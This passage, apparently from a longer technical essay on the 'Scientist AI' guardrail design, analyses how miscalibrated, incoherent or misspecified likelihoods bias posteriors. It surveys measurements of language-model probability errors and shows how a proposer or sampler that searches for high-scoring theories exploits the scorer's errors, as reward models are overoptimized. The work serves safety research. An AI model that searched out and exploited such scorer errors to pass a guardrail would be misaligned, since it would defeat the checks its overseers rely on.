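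The size of the mistake needed to produce a bias of 0.00004 nats depends on whether the network's probabilities are consistent. If they are not, the network only has to assign a probability of 0.50002 under the rival to every even-chance record, whichever way the record turned out. If the probabilities of an event and its opposite must sum to one, overestimating one outcome means underestimating the other, and most of the error cancels. The network would then have to assign 0.5045 where the true theory implies 0.50, while getting the rival's probabilities right. This mistake is over 200 times larger, though still small. Consistency therefore gives considerable protection against bias, which is one reason why violations of the rules of probability matter.

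In a causal model, a theory about a solvent can't affect the score of an unrelated record, because the program that computes tomorrow's weather doesn't depend on the solvent. The trained Predictor, however, takes the theory's wording as part of its input, so the wording can change unrelated scores, and any such changes enter the sum. If a system could recognize unrelated records and score them exactly equally under both theories, the margin would return to 0.036 nats per relevant record.

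Even if unrelated records cancel perfectly, the network would still have to read the true theory well. Suppose it reads the rival correctly but takes the 1 per cent theory to imply a higher injury rate. Once that rate passes about 6.3 per cent, the data favour the rival, because 0.01 per cent then better describes a record in which 99 uses in 100 are safe. By exaggerating the danger under the true theory, the network can end up forecasting almost no injuries. More records of solvent use would not correct this misreading, although a higher share of them in the data would raise the margin against influence from unrelated records.

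### Learning from wrong models

Statisticians have studied a closely related problem called misspecification, which occurs when none of the distributions a model includes generated the data. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006), by Kleijn and van der Vaart, shows that the posterior then concentrates near the candidates with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution, and describes how fast. Bengio and colleagues make the same point about their 2024 convergence result. If the true theory is missing, the set of closest theories takes its place.

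If the network's scores form proper probability distributions, the crossing condition is a special case of a more general rule that the posterior concentrates on the theory whose distribution, as scored by the network, is closest to the truth. In the fish example, the toxic theory as scored is 0.14 nats from the truth and the moderate theory is 0.09, so the posterior favors the moderate theory over the toxic one. Realizability can therefore fail in practice even when the class contains a sentence that describes the world correctly, because the network may not assign the correct distribution to any sentence. The earlier distinction between a wrong likelihood and a missing theory still helps decide what to repair, but the posterior goes wrong in the same way in both cases.

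The theorem is only moderately reassuring, and it has conditions. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, give examples in which the usual requirement, that the prior put some weight near the closest distribution, is not enough to guarantee concentration. More important for safety, the closest theory may not be the best one for the purpose. *Suboptimal behaviour of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification* makes this point about classifiers. Statisticians often use a standard method to turn classifiers into probability distributions so that they can apply Bayes' rule, but Bayesian inference on the result can perform suboptimally. In the solvent example, the divergence averages over all records, so a theory that is slightly better on the 999 unrelated records can beat a theory that is much better on the one the system is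 asked about.

A developer also cannot rule out the problem by testing. Some tests detect misspecification, but *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013) notes that "one cannot be sure that the model is well-specified". Tempering, which gives each observation less than its full weight, is the best-known remedy, but it has drawbacks.

### Biases measured in language models

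Researchers have found errors much larger than 0.00004 nats in language models. The cleanest experiment uses coins, because the exact answer is known. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) told models what percentage of the time a coin lands on heads, then measured the probability the models gave to heads on the next flip, averaged over 50 wordings of the prompt. Models without instruction training gave heads a probability of roughly 60 to 80 per cent, whatever percentage the prompt stated.

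Gupta and colleagues describe this as a poor prior. For a Scientist AI it would be a poor likelihood, since the stated percentage is a theory and the flip is an observation. If the theory says 50 per cent and the model answers 70, the error lowers the theory's log-likelihood by an average of 0.09 nats per flip of a fair coin, or about 9 nats in 100 flips. For answers from 60 to 80 per cent, the reduction ranges from 0.02 to 0.22 nats per flip. If the theory says 20 per cent and is true, an answer of 70 lowers its log-likelihood by an average of 0.53 nats per flip. The effect on comparisons between theories is even worse. An exact likelihood separates a 20 per cent coin from an 80 per cent coin by an average of 0.83 nats per flip, but a model that answers 70 per cent for both can't separate them, so the flips don't change their relative probabilities.

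The tested models were small, with at most about 12 billion parameters. Instruction-tuned versions did better, especially for coins that always or never land on heads. Within one model family, though, increasing the size from 70 million to 12 billion parameters did not help.

The same models did better when the prompt listed actual flips instead of stating a percentage. Three examples improved the predictions considerably, and Gupta and colleagues conclude that the updates were broadly Bayesian. But the models gave too little weight to earlier flips. In one test of 100 flips, the coin switched halfway from 75 per cent heads to 25 per cent. The predictions fitted a Bayesian calculation that multiplies the weight of all earlier flips by a constant factor at each new flip. That factor ranged from 0.31 to 0.91 across models, equivalent to a memory of between 1.4 and 11 flips. Discounting earlier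 flips makes sense when the coin changes, so the test may overstate the problem. But a system with a memory of 11 observations could never accumulate the evidence for a harm that strikes one user in 100.

Later work points to the opposite fault in larger models. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) showed seven open models of 3 to 70 billion parameters 100 coin flips, one at a time. The smaller models often stayed too close to the middle. The larger ones often moved towards 0 or 1 even when the exact calculation gave a moderate value, such as 0.745 for 75 heads in 100 flips. In another test, models judging who was at fault in a personal dispute favoured the person they were talking to more than they did when they only observed the same evidence. Such a bias always points the same way, so it would accumulate over every record that bears on a user's own conduct.

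Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, come closest to the Scientist AI's intended work. They built 96,000 hypotheses from published biology, such as that a certain drug lowers the activity of a certain gene in a certain line of cancer cells. For each hypothesis, they held back the experiment that tests it, showed the model up to 16 related results one at a time, and asked for the hypothesis's probability after each. The change in log-odds after each result is the weight of evidence the model gave it.

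A weight of evidence can be checked against outcomes. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025) states that when a calibrated method outputs a weight of w nats, that output is itself exactly w nats of evidence. Igoe and colleagues checked this by grouping updates by size, measuring how much the odds of a hypothesis being right actually shifted in each group, and fitting a slope. A slope of one means the updates are the right size, and a slope below one means they are too large.

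Every model overreacted to the evidence. Qwen3, an open model, had a slope of 0.13 when it answered without reasoning first, so its updates were about eight times too large. Igoe and colleagues reached a slope of 0.89 by training Qwen3 with a reward for accurate probabilities, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol fell between the two. Another of the trained versions had the best overall accuracy but a slope of only 0.41. For the three fish, a slope of 0.41 would turn a factor of 4 into a factor of 29 and raise the posterior for toxicity from 31 per cent to 77. A slope of 0.13 would raise it to 99.98 per cent.

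If a model inflated all evidence by the same factor, the true theory would still win, but the model would become certain too early. Uneven inflation is more dangerous. In 1,000 uses of the solvent, ten injuries contribute 46 nats for the true theory and 990 safe uses contribute 10 nats against it. A network that weighed the injuries correctly but counted each safe use 4.7 times too heavily would reach a tie, and any further inflation would favour the rival. Igoe and colleagues did not measure whether small updates are inflated more than large ones, but the way models state their beliefs suggests how this could happen. Models that wrote out their probabilities used fewer than 100 distinct values. Near 50 per cent, a step of one percentage point changes the log-odds by 0.04 nats, four times the weight of a safe use. A model that answers in whole percentages must therefore either ignore a safe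 use, which is the cautious error, or count it about four times over.

The errors also varied by kind of evidence, and the models tended to share them. All of the models gave too little weight to results from other drugs with the same mechanism. All except those trained for the task gave too much weight to summaries of a drug's effect on the whole genome, which are only indirect evidence about a single gene. Because the models erred in the same direction, averaging several of them would not turn these biases into random noise.

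#### What training removes

The reward that produced the slope of 0.89 requires labelled outcomes, which are available in biology but not for many of the Scientist AI's questions. An alternative is to train on the answers of an exact Bayesian calculation. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examines models trained this way. In each of five rounds, the models recommended one of three flights to a user with hidden preferences about price, duration, stops and departure time, then learned from the user's choice. The model trained on the Bayesian answers agreed with the exact Bayesian recommendation 84 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for a model trained on the user's true choices. The untrained model did little better than chance.

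This result supports the choice of the posterior as a training target, since learning from the ideal reasoner's uncertainty worked better than learning from the right answers. Tsvilodub and colleagues also used simple statistical probes to read the model's estimate of the user's preferences from its internal activity, and then computed the best recommendation from that estimate. These recommendations were about as accurate as the model's own, so the remaining error came from the model's beliefs rather than from how it turned them into choices. The researchers could compute the exact posterior because they had written the likelihood themselves, but no exact posterior is available to train on for theories stated in prose.

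Results are better on simple tasks. In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave current models tables of past cases and asked for the probability of an outcome in a new one. With no features or one feature per case, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Gemini models made no serious mistakes when allowed to reason. Errors in their beliefs appeared with three features and grew with five. Part of the loss apparently arose because the models assumed a different relationship between features and outcome from the one that generated the data, which is another case of misspecification.

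A model could score zero in that test and still be biased. Sun and colleagues measured belief errors by their effect on decisions at nine thresholds, so the test missed any error too small to change a decision. An error of 0.01 nats in the log-odds moves a probability of 50 per cent by a quarter of a percentage point, and the test would almost always miss it. The models could also work through the table step by step, whereas the Predictor has to give millions of scores.

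Asking for a likelihood directly is harder still. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a forecasting system that applies Bayes' rule explicitly and uses a language model to weigh each new piece of evidence. When asked for the log-likelihood ratio in a single step, the model gave inflated weights, often with the wrong sign. The system instead asks the model to rate from 0 to 10 how typical the evidence would be if the event were going to happen, and again if it were not. These ratings work better, but they are not probabilities.

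None of these experiments isolates the stray influence that matters in the solvent example. Igoe and colleagues come near it, because more than a third of the results they showed in the drug experiments were unrelated controls. Even for the model whose weights best followed the experts' ranking of relevance, the rank correlation was only 0.18 to 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement. A direct test would require no ground truth. One could score many unrelated records under both theories and average the difference, which should be zero. If the differences varied by about 0.01 nats from record to record, about 250,000 records would be enough to detect a bias of 0.00004 nats, at least for that pair of theories.

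## Likelihoods that break the rules of probability

The network that took "toxic" to mean a 95 per cent death rate was biased, but its probabilities were consistent. A compound could give fish a 0.95 chance of dying and a 0.05 chance of surviving, though the toxicologist meant a different compound. A network can also give probabilities that no compound could produce. The Predictor's formal definition allows this because it treats "the fish died", "the fish did not die" and every combination of such statements as separate queries, each with its own answer between 0 and 1.

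Probabilities are coherent if one probability distribution could have produced all of them. Four tests cover the failures that matter most for a posterior:

| Test | What coherence requires |
|---|---|
| Negation | The probabilities of a statement and its negation sum to one |
| Conjunction | "A and B" is never more probable than A |
| Exchangeability | If the order of the observations carries no information, changing it leaves their joint probability the same |
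| Normalization | The probabilities a theory gives to all possible observations sum to one |

### What each failure does to the posterior

Suppose the network assigns a fish a 0.95 chance of dying and a 0.20 chance of living under the toxic theory. If the laboratory reports that two fish died and one lived, the theory's likelihood is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.20, or 0.18, and its posterior is 39 per cent. If the laboratory instead reports that two fish died and one did not, and the network assigns "did not die" a probability of 0.05, the posterior is 14 per cent, even though both reports describe the same result.

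Conjunction errors can mislead a guardrail. Suppose the network assigns a 2 per cent probability to serious harm from releasing an answer, but a 5 per cent probability to serious harm from releasing it through contaminated drinking water. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely. If the risk when the system abstains is 0.2 per cent under either description, the excess is 2.3 nats for the general question and 3.3 for the specific one. With a threshold of 3 nats, the guardrail releases the answer if the designers asked about harm in general and withholds it if they asked about water.

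When a network scores each observation given the earlier ones, their order can change the likelihood. Suppose it scores death, death, survival correctly under the toxic theory, at 0.128. If the survival comes first, the network lowers its probability of death for the next two fish, giving 0.2 × 0.70 × 0.75, or 0.105. The posterior for toxicity then drops from 31 per cent to 27 per cent solely because the order changed. The short memories that Gupta and colleagues measured would have a similar effect, since they give the latest observations extra weight.

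*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) proposed testing for this with the martingale property, which is related to the one behind the 2024 harm bound. A Bayesian's current forecast must equal the average of her possible forecasts after the next observation, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. The toxicologist gives the fourth fish a 38.5 per cent chance of dying. If it dies, her forecast for the fifth fish rises to 58.4 per cent, and if it lives, the forecast falls to 26 per cent. The average of these, weighted by 0.385 and 0.615, is again 38.5 per cent. A model whose forecasts drift on average is not using Bayes' rule on exchangeable data, whatever its prior. *From Prompts to Posteriors* cites Falck and colleagues as having found that language models violate exchangeability, along with 2026 work suggesting that models are Bayesian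 only on average over the possible orderings of the data. Averaging over orderings may therefore help, but it would take many more calls to the network.

### Gaining odds without predicting better

A normalization failure does the most damage because the error grows with each observation. Suppose a compound kills exactly half the fish exposed to it. One theory predicts this, and the network correctly scores each outcome at 0.50. A second theory makes the same prediction in different words, but the network scores each outcome at 0.55, so the two scores sum to 1.1. Whether a fish lives or dies, the odds in favour of the second theory are multiplied by 1.1. After 100 fish, they have grown by a factor of 1.1 to the power of 100, which is about 13,800 (9.5 nats). If the second theory started at odds of 1 to 1,000, it would end at almost 14 to 1 in favour, even though both theories made the same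 prediction for every fish.

The surplus need not be spread evenly. If the first theory gives the true probability p(z) to each outcome z, and the second has scores q(z), the second theory's average gain per observation is

Σ p(z) log [q(z) / p(z)] ≤ log Σ q(z)

A theory whose scores total 1.1 therefore gains at most 0.095 nats per observation on average, and it gains the full amount only if its scores are proportional to the true probabilities. With scores of 0.60 for death and 0.50 for survival, it would gain a factor of about 9,100 from 50 deaths in 100.

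A surplus can also make up for bad predictions. For a compound that kills 80 per cent of fish, the theory that it kills 60 per cent loses an average of 0.092 nats per fish relative to the correct theory. If the network's scores for the 60 per cent theory are in the right proportion but sum to 1.1, that theory gains 0.095 nats per fish and slowly overtakes the correct one.

Bayes' rule does not remove the surplus, because it normalizes across theories and not across the observations within each theory. But if every theory's scores summed to 1.1, the surplus would cancel. The harm comes when the totals differ between theories, because the differences act like the constant biases that build up with the data.

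In the fish example, dividing each theory's scores by their total fixes the problem. But a paragraph from a laboratory report has no short list of alternatives whose scores can be added up. Conventional language models avoid the problem because their last step rescales the probabilities of the next word to sum to one. The Predictor scores whole statements one at a time, with no step that makes the scores of rival statements sum to one.

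The same argument can be made with bets. If someone gives probability 0.6 to one outcome and 0.5 to the only alternative, they should be willing to pay 1.1 for two contracts that together pay exactly 1. A set of bets that loses money whatever happens is called a Dutch book. *From Prompts to Posteriors* uses the fact that probabilities allow a Dutch book exactly when they break the axioms, so the guaranteed loss can be used to measure incoherence.

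### One question, several answers

The Predictor's two routes to an answer, directly or by averaging over latent statements, correspond to the two sides of an equation. For a query X and the possible states z of the latent statements,

P(X) = Σ P(z) P(X | z)

This identity, the law of total probability, holds for every coherent distribution, so the two routes would agree if the network were coherent. Bengio and colleagues describe the kind of fast neural computation that produces a direct answer as "potentially incoherent", and they introduced the averaging partly to improve on it. But in 2026 they write Q(y | x) for the result of either route, so the symbol in the honesty claim stands for at least two numbers when the routes disagree.

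For example, a network might answer 31 per cent when asked directly how likely the compound is to be toxic, perhaps because it has learned from many similar reports. If asked separately for its prior and likelihoods, the same network might misread "toxic" as before, and Bayes' rule would then give 14 per cent. *BASIL* (2025), a study of sycophancy, makes this kind of comparison between a language model's stated estimates and the posteriors that Bayes' rule implies.

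The exact posterior is still well defined, so the honesty claim still has a definite target. But the real system has no single approximation to that posterior, and something has to choose among the answers. The claim by Fornasiere and colleagues that an impartial estimator makes a misleading generator harmless therefore requires coherence as well as impartiality. If one set of latent statements leads to 14 per cent and another to 25, whatever chooses the latent statements also chooses the answer, even if the estimator scored every statement impartially. A rule that fixed the choice of latent statements in advance would stop anyone from making it for its consequences, so the answer could remain non-strategic, but the rule would not show which number was right.

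### What newer models do

The first studies found several kinds of failure. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) tested models using identities that any probability distribution must satisfy and repeated questions about the same event. The models' judgments were often incoherent, with systematic deviations like those of people. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka et al., 2024) introduced checks for forecasts whose outcomes aren't yet known. Besides the negation check, these require that paraphrases get the same probability, that a consequence be at least as probable as what implies it, and that P(A) + P(B) equal P(A or B) + P(A and B).

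Newer models do better on some of these tests. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) gives as an example of incoherence a model that assigns an event a 60 per cent chance but refuses a bet on it at 2 to 1. Such conflicts were much rarer in the most capable models. Weaker models' answers sometimes fitted a single underlying estimate, reported on a different numerical scale for each way of asking. Correcting for the scale might help in those cases.

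Commercial systems built to output probabilities still break these rules. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested Jev, a TypeSafe model that, like the Predictor, answers a question about a text with a probability instead of words. Each of the 160 texts had exactly one correct label out of three. Jev's probabilities for "the label is X" and "the label is not X" should sum to one, but the sum was off by 0.064 on average, about five times what variation between identical calls would explain. Its probabilities for the three labels, asked about separately, summed to 1.14 on average. A surplus of that size would add 0.13 nats per observation to a theory's log-likelihood, more than in the fish example. The comparison is loose because the paper summed over the labels for a text, not over the observations a theory allows. A surplus would also bias the posterior only if it differed between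 theories.

They also read probabilities out of Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, in two ways. The probability that its next word was "yes" violated the negation rule by 0.293 on average, and the probability it wrote down when asked violated the rule by 0.122. The two readouts erred in opposite directions. With the next-word readout, the model rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. A developer who turned such a model into a guardrail would get different posteriors depending on the readout.

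In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested the two routes of the Scientist AI on seven current models, none of which had received the Scientist AI's training. In one item, three sources of varying reliability report on whether a textile plant will close. In separate calls, the model gives the probability of closure, the probability that one particular source is careful, and the probabilities of closure if that source is careful and if it is careless. The correct values for the last three are 0.258, 0.114 and 0.374. The weighted average 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 is 0.307, which is also the correct direct answer. Potash measured the gap in log-odds between each model's direct answer and its weighted average, and compared the direct answers with the correct ones.

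| Model | Average gap (nats) | Persistent gap (nats) | Error against the truth where the gap was at most 0.1 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.41 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.34 |

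The persistent gap is what remains after correcting for the effect of rewording the question. It is a root-mean-square over a smaller set of items, so a few large gaps can push it above the average, as they did for DeepSeek. Its confidence interval excluded zero only for GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku. Asking again with different wording would reduce most of GLM's incoherence but not Gemini's. The persistent gaps also varied from item to item with little common direction, so a fixed correction would not remove them.

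Every model's probabilities for the states of the hidden variable summed to one or close to it, with a median error of at most 0.02. On synthetic items that stated every number, average gaps stayed below 0.06 nats. They grew when the model had to turn words such as "usually" into probabilities and infer a hidden fact from several linked claims, reaching 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. *From Prompts to Posteriors* found similarly that current reasoning models calculated exact posteriors when the researchers had fixed the likelihood, and that with code they came close on problems without an exact formula. The arithmetic of Bayes' rule therefore seems to be the easy part for these models, but the Scientist AI also needs them, or a network like them, to supply the likelihood.

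Longer reasoning did not improve coherence in Potash's test. The two most coherent models used 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while Grok, Gemini and GLM used 4,400 to 7,200. When a model answered the same question in three wordings, its answers were no more coherent for the wording that drew more reasoning.

Other researchers have tested whether models update their beliefs on evidence as Bayes' rule requires. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger models without instruction training came closer to doing so. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that agreement with Bayes' rule declined over long interactions, and that in early rounds a model's internal beliefs updated much more consistently with the rule than its stated beliefs did. Both papers measured the correlation between actual and ideal updates, which ignores the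 updates' overall size. A model whose updates were all eight times too large, roughly as Qwen3's were in the biology experiments, could still score perfectly.

### Training against inconsistency

Bengio and colleagues want to train incoherence away, through the penalty for contradictions in the training loss J. They state the properties J must have without giving a formula, but they take the idea of training by removing inconsistency from one of their number. Richardson (2022), in *Loss as the Inconsistency of a Probabilistic Dependency Graph*, treats a model as a collection of claims about probabilities, each held with some confidence β. The collection's inconsistency is the smallest total disagreement that any single distribution μ can have with the claims:

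inconsistency = minimum over μ of Σᵢ βᵢ D(μ‖pᵢ)

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence and pᵢ is the distribution in claim i. Take the network that gave a fish a 0.95 chance of dying and a 0.20 chance of living. The second number implies a 0.80 chance of dying. If both claims have a confidence of 1, the best compromise is about 0.90, and the inconsistency is 0.057 nats. Training would move both numbers towards agreement, where the inconsistency is zero.

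The same measure captures how well a network fits data. Suppose one claim is a record that the fish died, held with unlimited confidence, and the other is the network's forecast, which gave that outcome a probability of 0.95. The minimum is then −log 0.95, or 0.051 nats, which is the ordinary logarithmic penalty for that forecast. Richardson showed that many standard training losses arise this way, so one quantity can penalize a network for contradicting its records and for contradicting itself.

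Even so, as Bengio and colleagues concede, the Predictor will never be fully consistent. One reason is that equivalent mathematical statements must get the same probability, but discovering that they are equivalent can take more computation than the network has. Another is that training can check only a sample of the possible combinations of queries. Because J is a weighted average over queries, it can be low even when errors on rare queries are large.

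The 2026 design therefore gives the guardrail's harm questions a minimum share of the weight in J. Suppose that share is 1 per cent and training brings J down to 0.001 nats. The average loss on harm questions is then at most 0.1 nats. If the loss on each question were the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the posterior, a loss of 0.1 nats would still allow the network to give a harm a probability of 0.25 per cent when its posterior probability is 5 per cent. This understates the log-probability of the harm by 3 nats, which is as large as the whole threshold in the drinking-water example.

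### Coherent and wrong

Even if training removed every contradiction, the network that reads "toxic" as a 95 per cent death rate would still pass all four tests. Its probabilities for death and survival sum to one, the order of the fish does not matter, and its direct answer of 14 per cent could match the one that Bayes' rule gives from its own likelihoods. A network that gave every fish an independent 50 per cent chance of dying, whatever the compound, would also pass. Coherence only rules out inconsistent combinations of probabilities, so to rule out these two networks, J would need either the exact likelihoods, which nobody can compute for theories in prose, or records that the networks predict badly.

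The penalty also does not determine which of two conflicting numbers should change. If the network gives 31 per cent directly and 14 per cent through its likelihoods, the compromise with equal confidence is 21 per cent, so training would lower the correct 31 per cent as well as raise the incorrect 14 per cent. Potash's results show that neither route is reliably better. Where the gap was larger than 0.5 nats, the weighted average was closer to the truth than the direct answer in 64 per cent of Gemini's cases, but only 38 per cent of DeepSeek's and 28 per cent of Haiku's.

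The gap is still useful as a warning sign because it can be measured without knowing the truth. Each model's error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large on answers with gaps above 0.5 nats as on answers with gaps of at most 0.1. A small gap gives much less assurance, since even coherent answers missed the truth by 0.21 to 0.41 nats on average (last column of the table). An error of 0.25 nats turns a probability of 50 per cent into 56. Most of the error came from items that described probabilities in words. Across all the models, direct answers missed by 0.09 nats on average where the item stated the numbers and by 0.69, a factor of two in the odds, where it did not. Part of that larger error is disagreement about what "usually" means, the same problem as with "toxic".

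This limits another protection in the 2026 design. Bengio and colleagues argue that if the Explainer offers a plausible argument that does not support its conclusion, the probabilities of the latent statements must contradict one another, and J will penalize them. But suppose the Explainer argues that a new compound is safe because it resembles a safe one, and the network gives such a compound a 99 per cent chance of being harmless when the evidence supports 60 per cent. If the network's other probabilities agree with the 99 per cent, J has no contradiction to penalize.

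## What happens when something searches for the likelihood's mistakes

If a network gives a new compound a 99 per cent chance of being harmless when the evidence supports 60 per cent, the error does little damage unless someone asks about that compound or something searches for cases like it. The Explainer proposes statements for the Predictor to score, and an AI agent may propose actions for the guardrail to approve. If either of them learns which proposals score well, it will find both the good ones and the ones the network overrates.

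### Why the best-scoring theory is usually overrated

Suppose a million theories explain the data equally well and have the same exact score (the logarithm of prior times likelihood). The network's scores differ from the exact ones by independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and a standard deviation of s nats. If s is 2, a developer who checks a few hundred theories at random will find errors of about two nats in both directions and no bias. But the theory with the highest network score is the one with the largest positive error.

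A short argument limits how large that error is on average. For N theories with errors e₁ to e_N, and any positive number t,

exp(t × E[max e]) ≤ E[exp(t × max e)] ≤ Σᵢ E[exp(t eᵢ)] = N exp(t²s²/2)

The first step holds because the exponential curve bends upwards, and the second because the largest term of a sum of positive numbers can't exceed the sum. Taking logarithms and choosing the t that gives the tightest limit, which is √(2 ln N)/s, leaves

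E[max e] ≤ s √(2 ln N)

For s = 2 and N = 1,000,000, the limit is 10.5 nats. The true average is about 9.7 nats, which makes the winner look roughly 16,000 times as probable as an equally good theory scored without error.

A system that follows Bayes' rule doesn't pick the top theory. It draws theories in proportion to their probability, which means in proportion to the exponential of their score. This favours overrated theories too, but less strongly. The errors of the theories it draws have a density proportional to

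exp(−e²/2s²) × exp(e) ∝ exp(−(e − s²)²/2s²)

This is again a normal distribution with standard deviation s, but its mean is s² instead of zero. With s = 2, the theories drawn are overrated by 4 nats on average, a factor of 55.

| How the system chooses among equally good theories | s = 0.5 | s = 1 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| In proportion to the exponentiated score | 0.25 | 1 | 4 |
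| Best of 1,000 (upper limit) | 1.9 | 3.7 | 7.4 |
| Best of 1,000,000 (upper limit) | 2.6 | 5.3 | 10.5 |

Halving s halves the error of the highest-scoring theory but cuts the error of a sampled theory to a quarter, so sampling is much safer when the network is fairly accurate. This advantage disappears as s approaches √(2 ln N), about 5.3 for a million theories, because the few highest-scoring theories then hold most of the probability and sampling nearly always returns one of them.

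Errors that add up over many records can easily reach that size. The solvent example had a million records, which gave 36 nats of evidence for the true theory that the solvent injures 1 per cent of its users. With independent errors of 0.01 nats per record, each theory's total score is typically off by 10 nats, and the true theory would nearly always beat a single rival. But if something tries a million wordings of the rival and keeps the best, the winner's error averages about 49 nats, more than the evidence for the true theory. A prior that favours short theories offsets part of this. Singling out one of a million wordings takes about 20 bits, which lowers the rival's score by 13.8 nats and leaves it a net gain of 35 nats, just below the 36 nats of evidence. With a billion wordings, the net gain is about 40 nats and the rival wins. If the system searched equally hard for good wordings of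 the true theory, both theories would gain the same amount and the search would do no harm.

The harm therefore comes from unequal searching or unequal errors. Suppose half the theories are programs, which a computer scores exactly, and half are in prose, which the network scores with s = 2. If all the theories are equally good, the errors multiply the total weight of the prose theories by exp(s²/2), about 7.4. A sampler would then draw prose theories 88 per cent of the time, only because the network scores them less accurately.

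These calculations assume independent, normally distributed errors. Assuming independence probably overstates the problem, because two wordings of the same theory share much of their error, and a search can't select for an error that all the candidates share. But large errors are probably more common than a normal distribution predicts, which would make the problem worse. If the errors followed a Laplace distribution with the same standard deviation of 2 nats, the highest-scoring of a million theories would be overrated by about 19 nats. Sampling would also lose its advantage, because the average error of the sampled theories would keep growing with the number of candidates.

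### A sampler that learns the errors

Nobody can list a million theories for every question, so a practical system would train a network to propose good ones directly. This is called amortized inference because the network does the search once, during training, and then answers new queries quickly. Bengio and colleagues suggested it in 2024 for estimating the posteriors a guardrail needs, and the 2026 Explainer is a model of this general kind.

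The method they cite for language models comes from *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (Hu, Jain and colleagues, 2023), which Bengio co-wrote. It concerns hidden text that connects a beginning to an end. In one example, the beginning is "The cat was hungry" and the end is "Now the cat is sleepy, not hungry". A language model can easily score a proposed middle, such as "She ate a mouse". The score is the probability of the middle given the beginning (the prior) multiplied by the probability of the end given both (the likelihood). But the model can't easily generate middles with the right probabilities, because it writes from left to right and would have to account for the end before reaching it.

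Hu and colleagues train a generative flow network to do this. The network builds a text one token at a time and may stop after any token. Training gives each complete text Z a reward, which is prior times likelihood, and aims for

q(Z) ∝ R(Z) = P(Z | beginning) × P(end | beginning, Z)

where q(Z) is the probability that the network produces Z. The loss compares a text with any longer text that extends it. If the longer text has a quarter of the reward, the network should write it and stop a quarter as often as it stops at the shorter one. The loss is the square of the logarithmic mismatch, added up over all such pairs within a text. It can reach zero on every text at once, and then the network samples exactly in proportion to reward.

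Ordinary reinforcement learning pushes a network towards the texts with the highest rewards. To show how flow-network training differs, Hu and colleagues asked GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, for random integers between 0 and 100. Its answers were far from uniform. Reinforcement learning that rewarded every valid number taught it to give valid numbers but left the distribution badly skewed. After flow-network training, the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution fell from 3.37 to 0.0000975.

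At least on simple tasks, a flow network adds almost no error of its own but reproduces any error in the reward. In the fish experiment, a perfectly trained flow network would propose "toxic" 31 per cent of the time if it learned from the exact likelihood, and 14 per cent if it learned from the network that misreads the word. Its training loss would be zero in both cases. With many theories, it would act as the proportional sampler in the table, and the learned likelihood would overrate its average proposal by s² nats.

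In Hu and colleagues' method, one pretrained language model both supplies the reward and provides the flow network's initial weights. The sampler therefore starts out likely to write text that the scorer rates as probable, whether or not it is right. Training also draws partly on a store of earlier samples, so once the sampler finds an overrated text, it will train on it repeatedly. Hu and colleagues warn that other methods, which settle on a few high-scoring texts, produce "overoptimized samplers" when the target is wrong. A flow network spreads its samples more widely, which helps explain some of their results. On integer arithmetic with 50 worked examples, it outperformed both supervised fine-tuning and reward-maximizing reinforcement learning by 63 per cent. The language model's scores were evidently good enough for that task, but it is harder to know whether they are good enough for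 a question about an untested compound, where nobody has an answer to compare with.

The 2026 design gives the Explainer less power than this, because the Predictor assigns the probabilities and training then adjusts them. Searching during training therefore has an advantage, since an overrated statement that the Explainer keeps proposing will get more correction than one it never finds, provided that something contradicts it. But if the Explainer learns to prefer statements that make the records look probable, it will also prefer those whose explanatory power the Predictor exaggerates. More training won't remove an exaggeration that no record or other probability conflicts with.

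### Evidence from reward models

Researchers have studied this kind of search most closely in the training of chatbots. Developers often train a reward model to predict which answers people will approve of, and then use reinforcement learning to make the chatbot's answers score well. To stop the chatbot from drifting too far, they subtract a penalty of β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original model. The best policy under this rule has a simple form:

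π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β)

where π₀ is the original model and R is the reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the original model as a prior and the exponentiated reward as evidence, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes the same formula as "exponentially tilting" the original model by the reward. When β is 1 and the reward is a log-likelihood, the formula is Bayes' rule. The analysis of sampled theories therefore carries over to chatbots, and an answer's reward is overrated by s²/β on average. Halving the penalty doubles the error.

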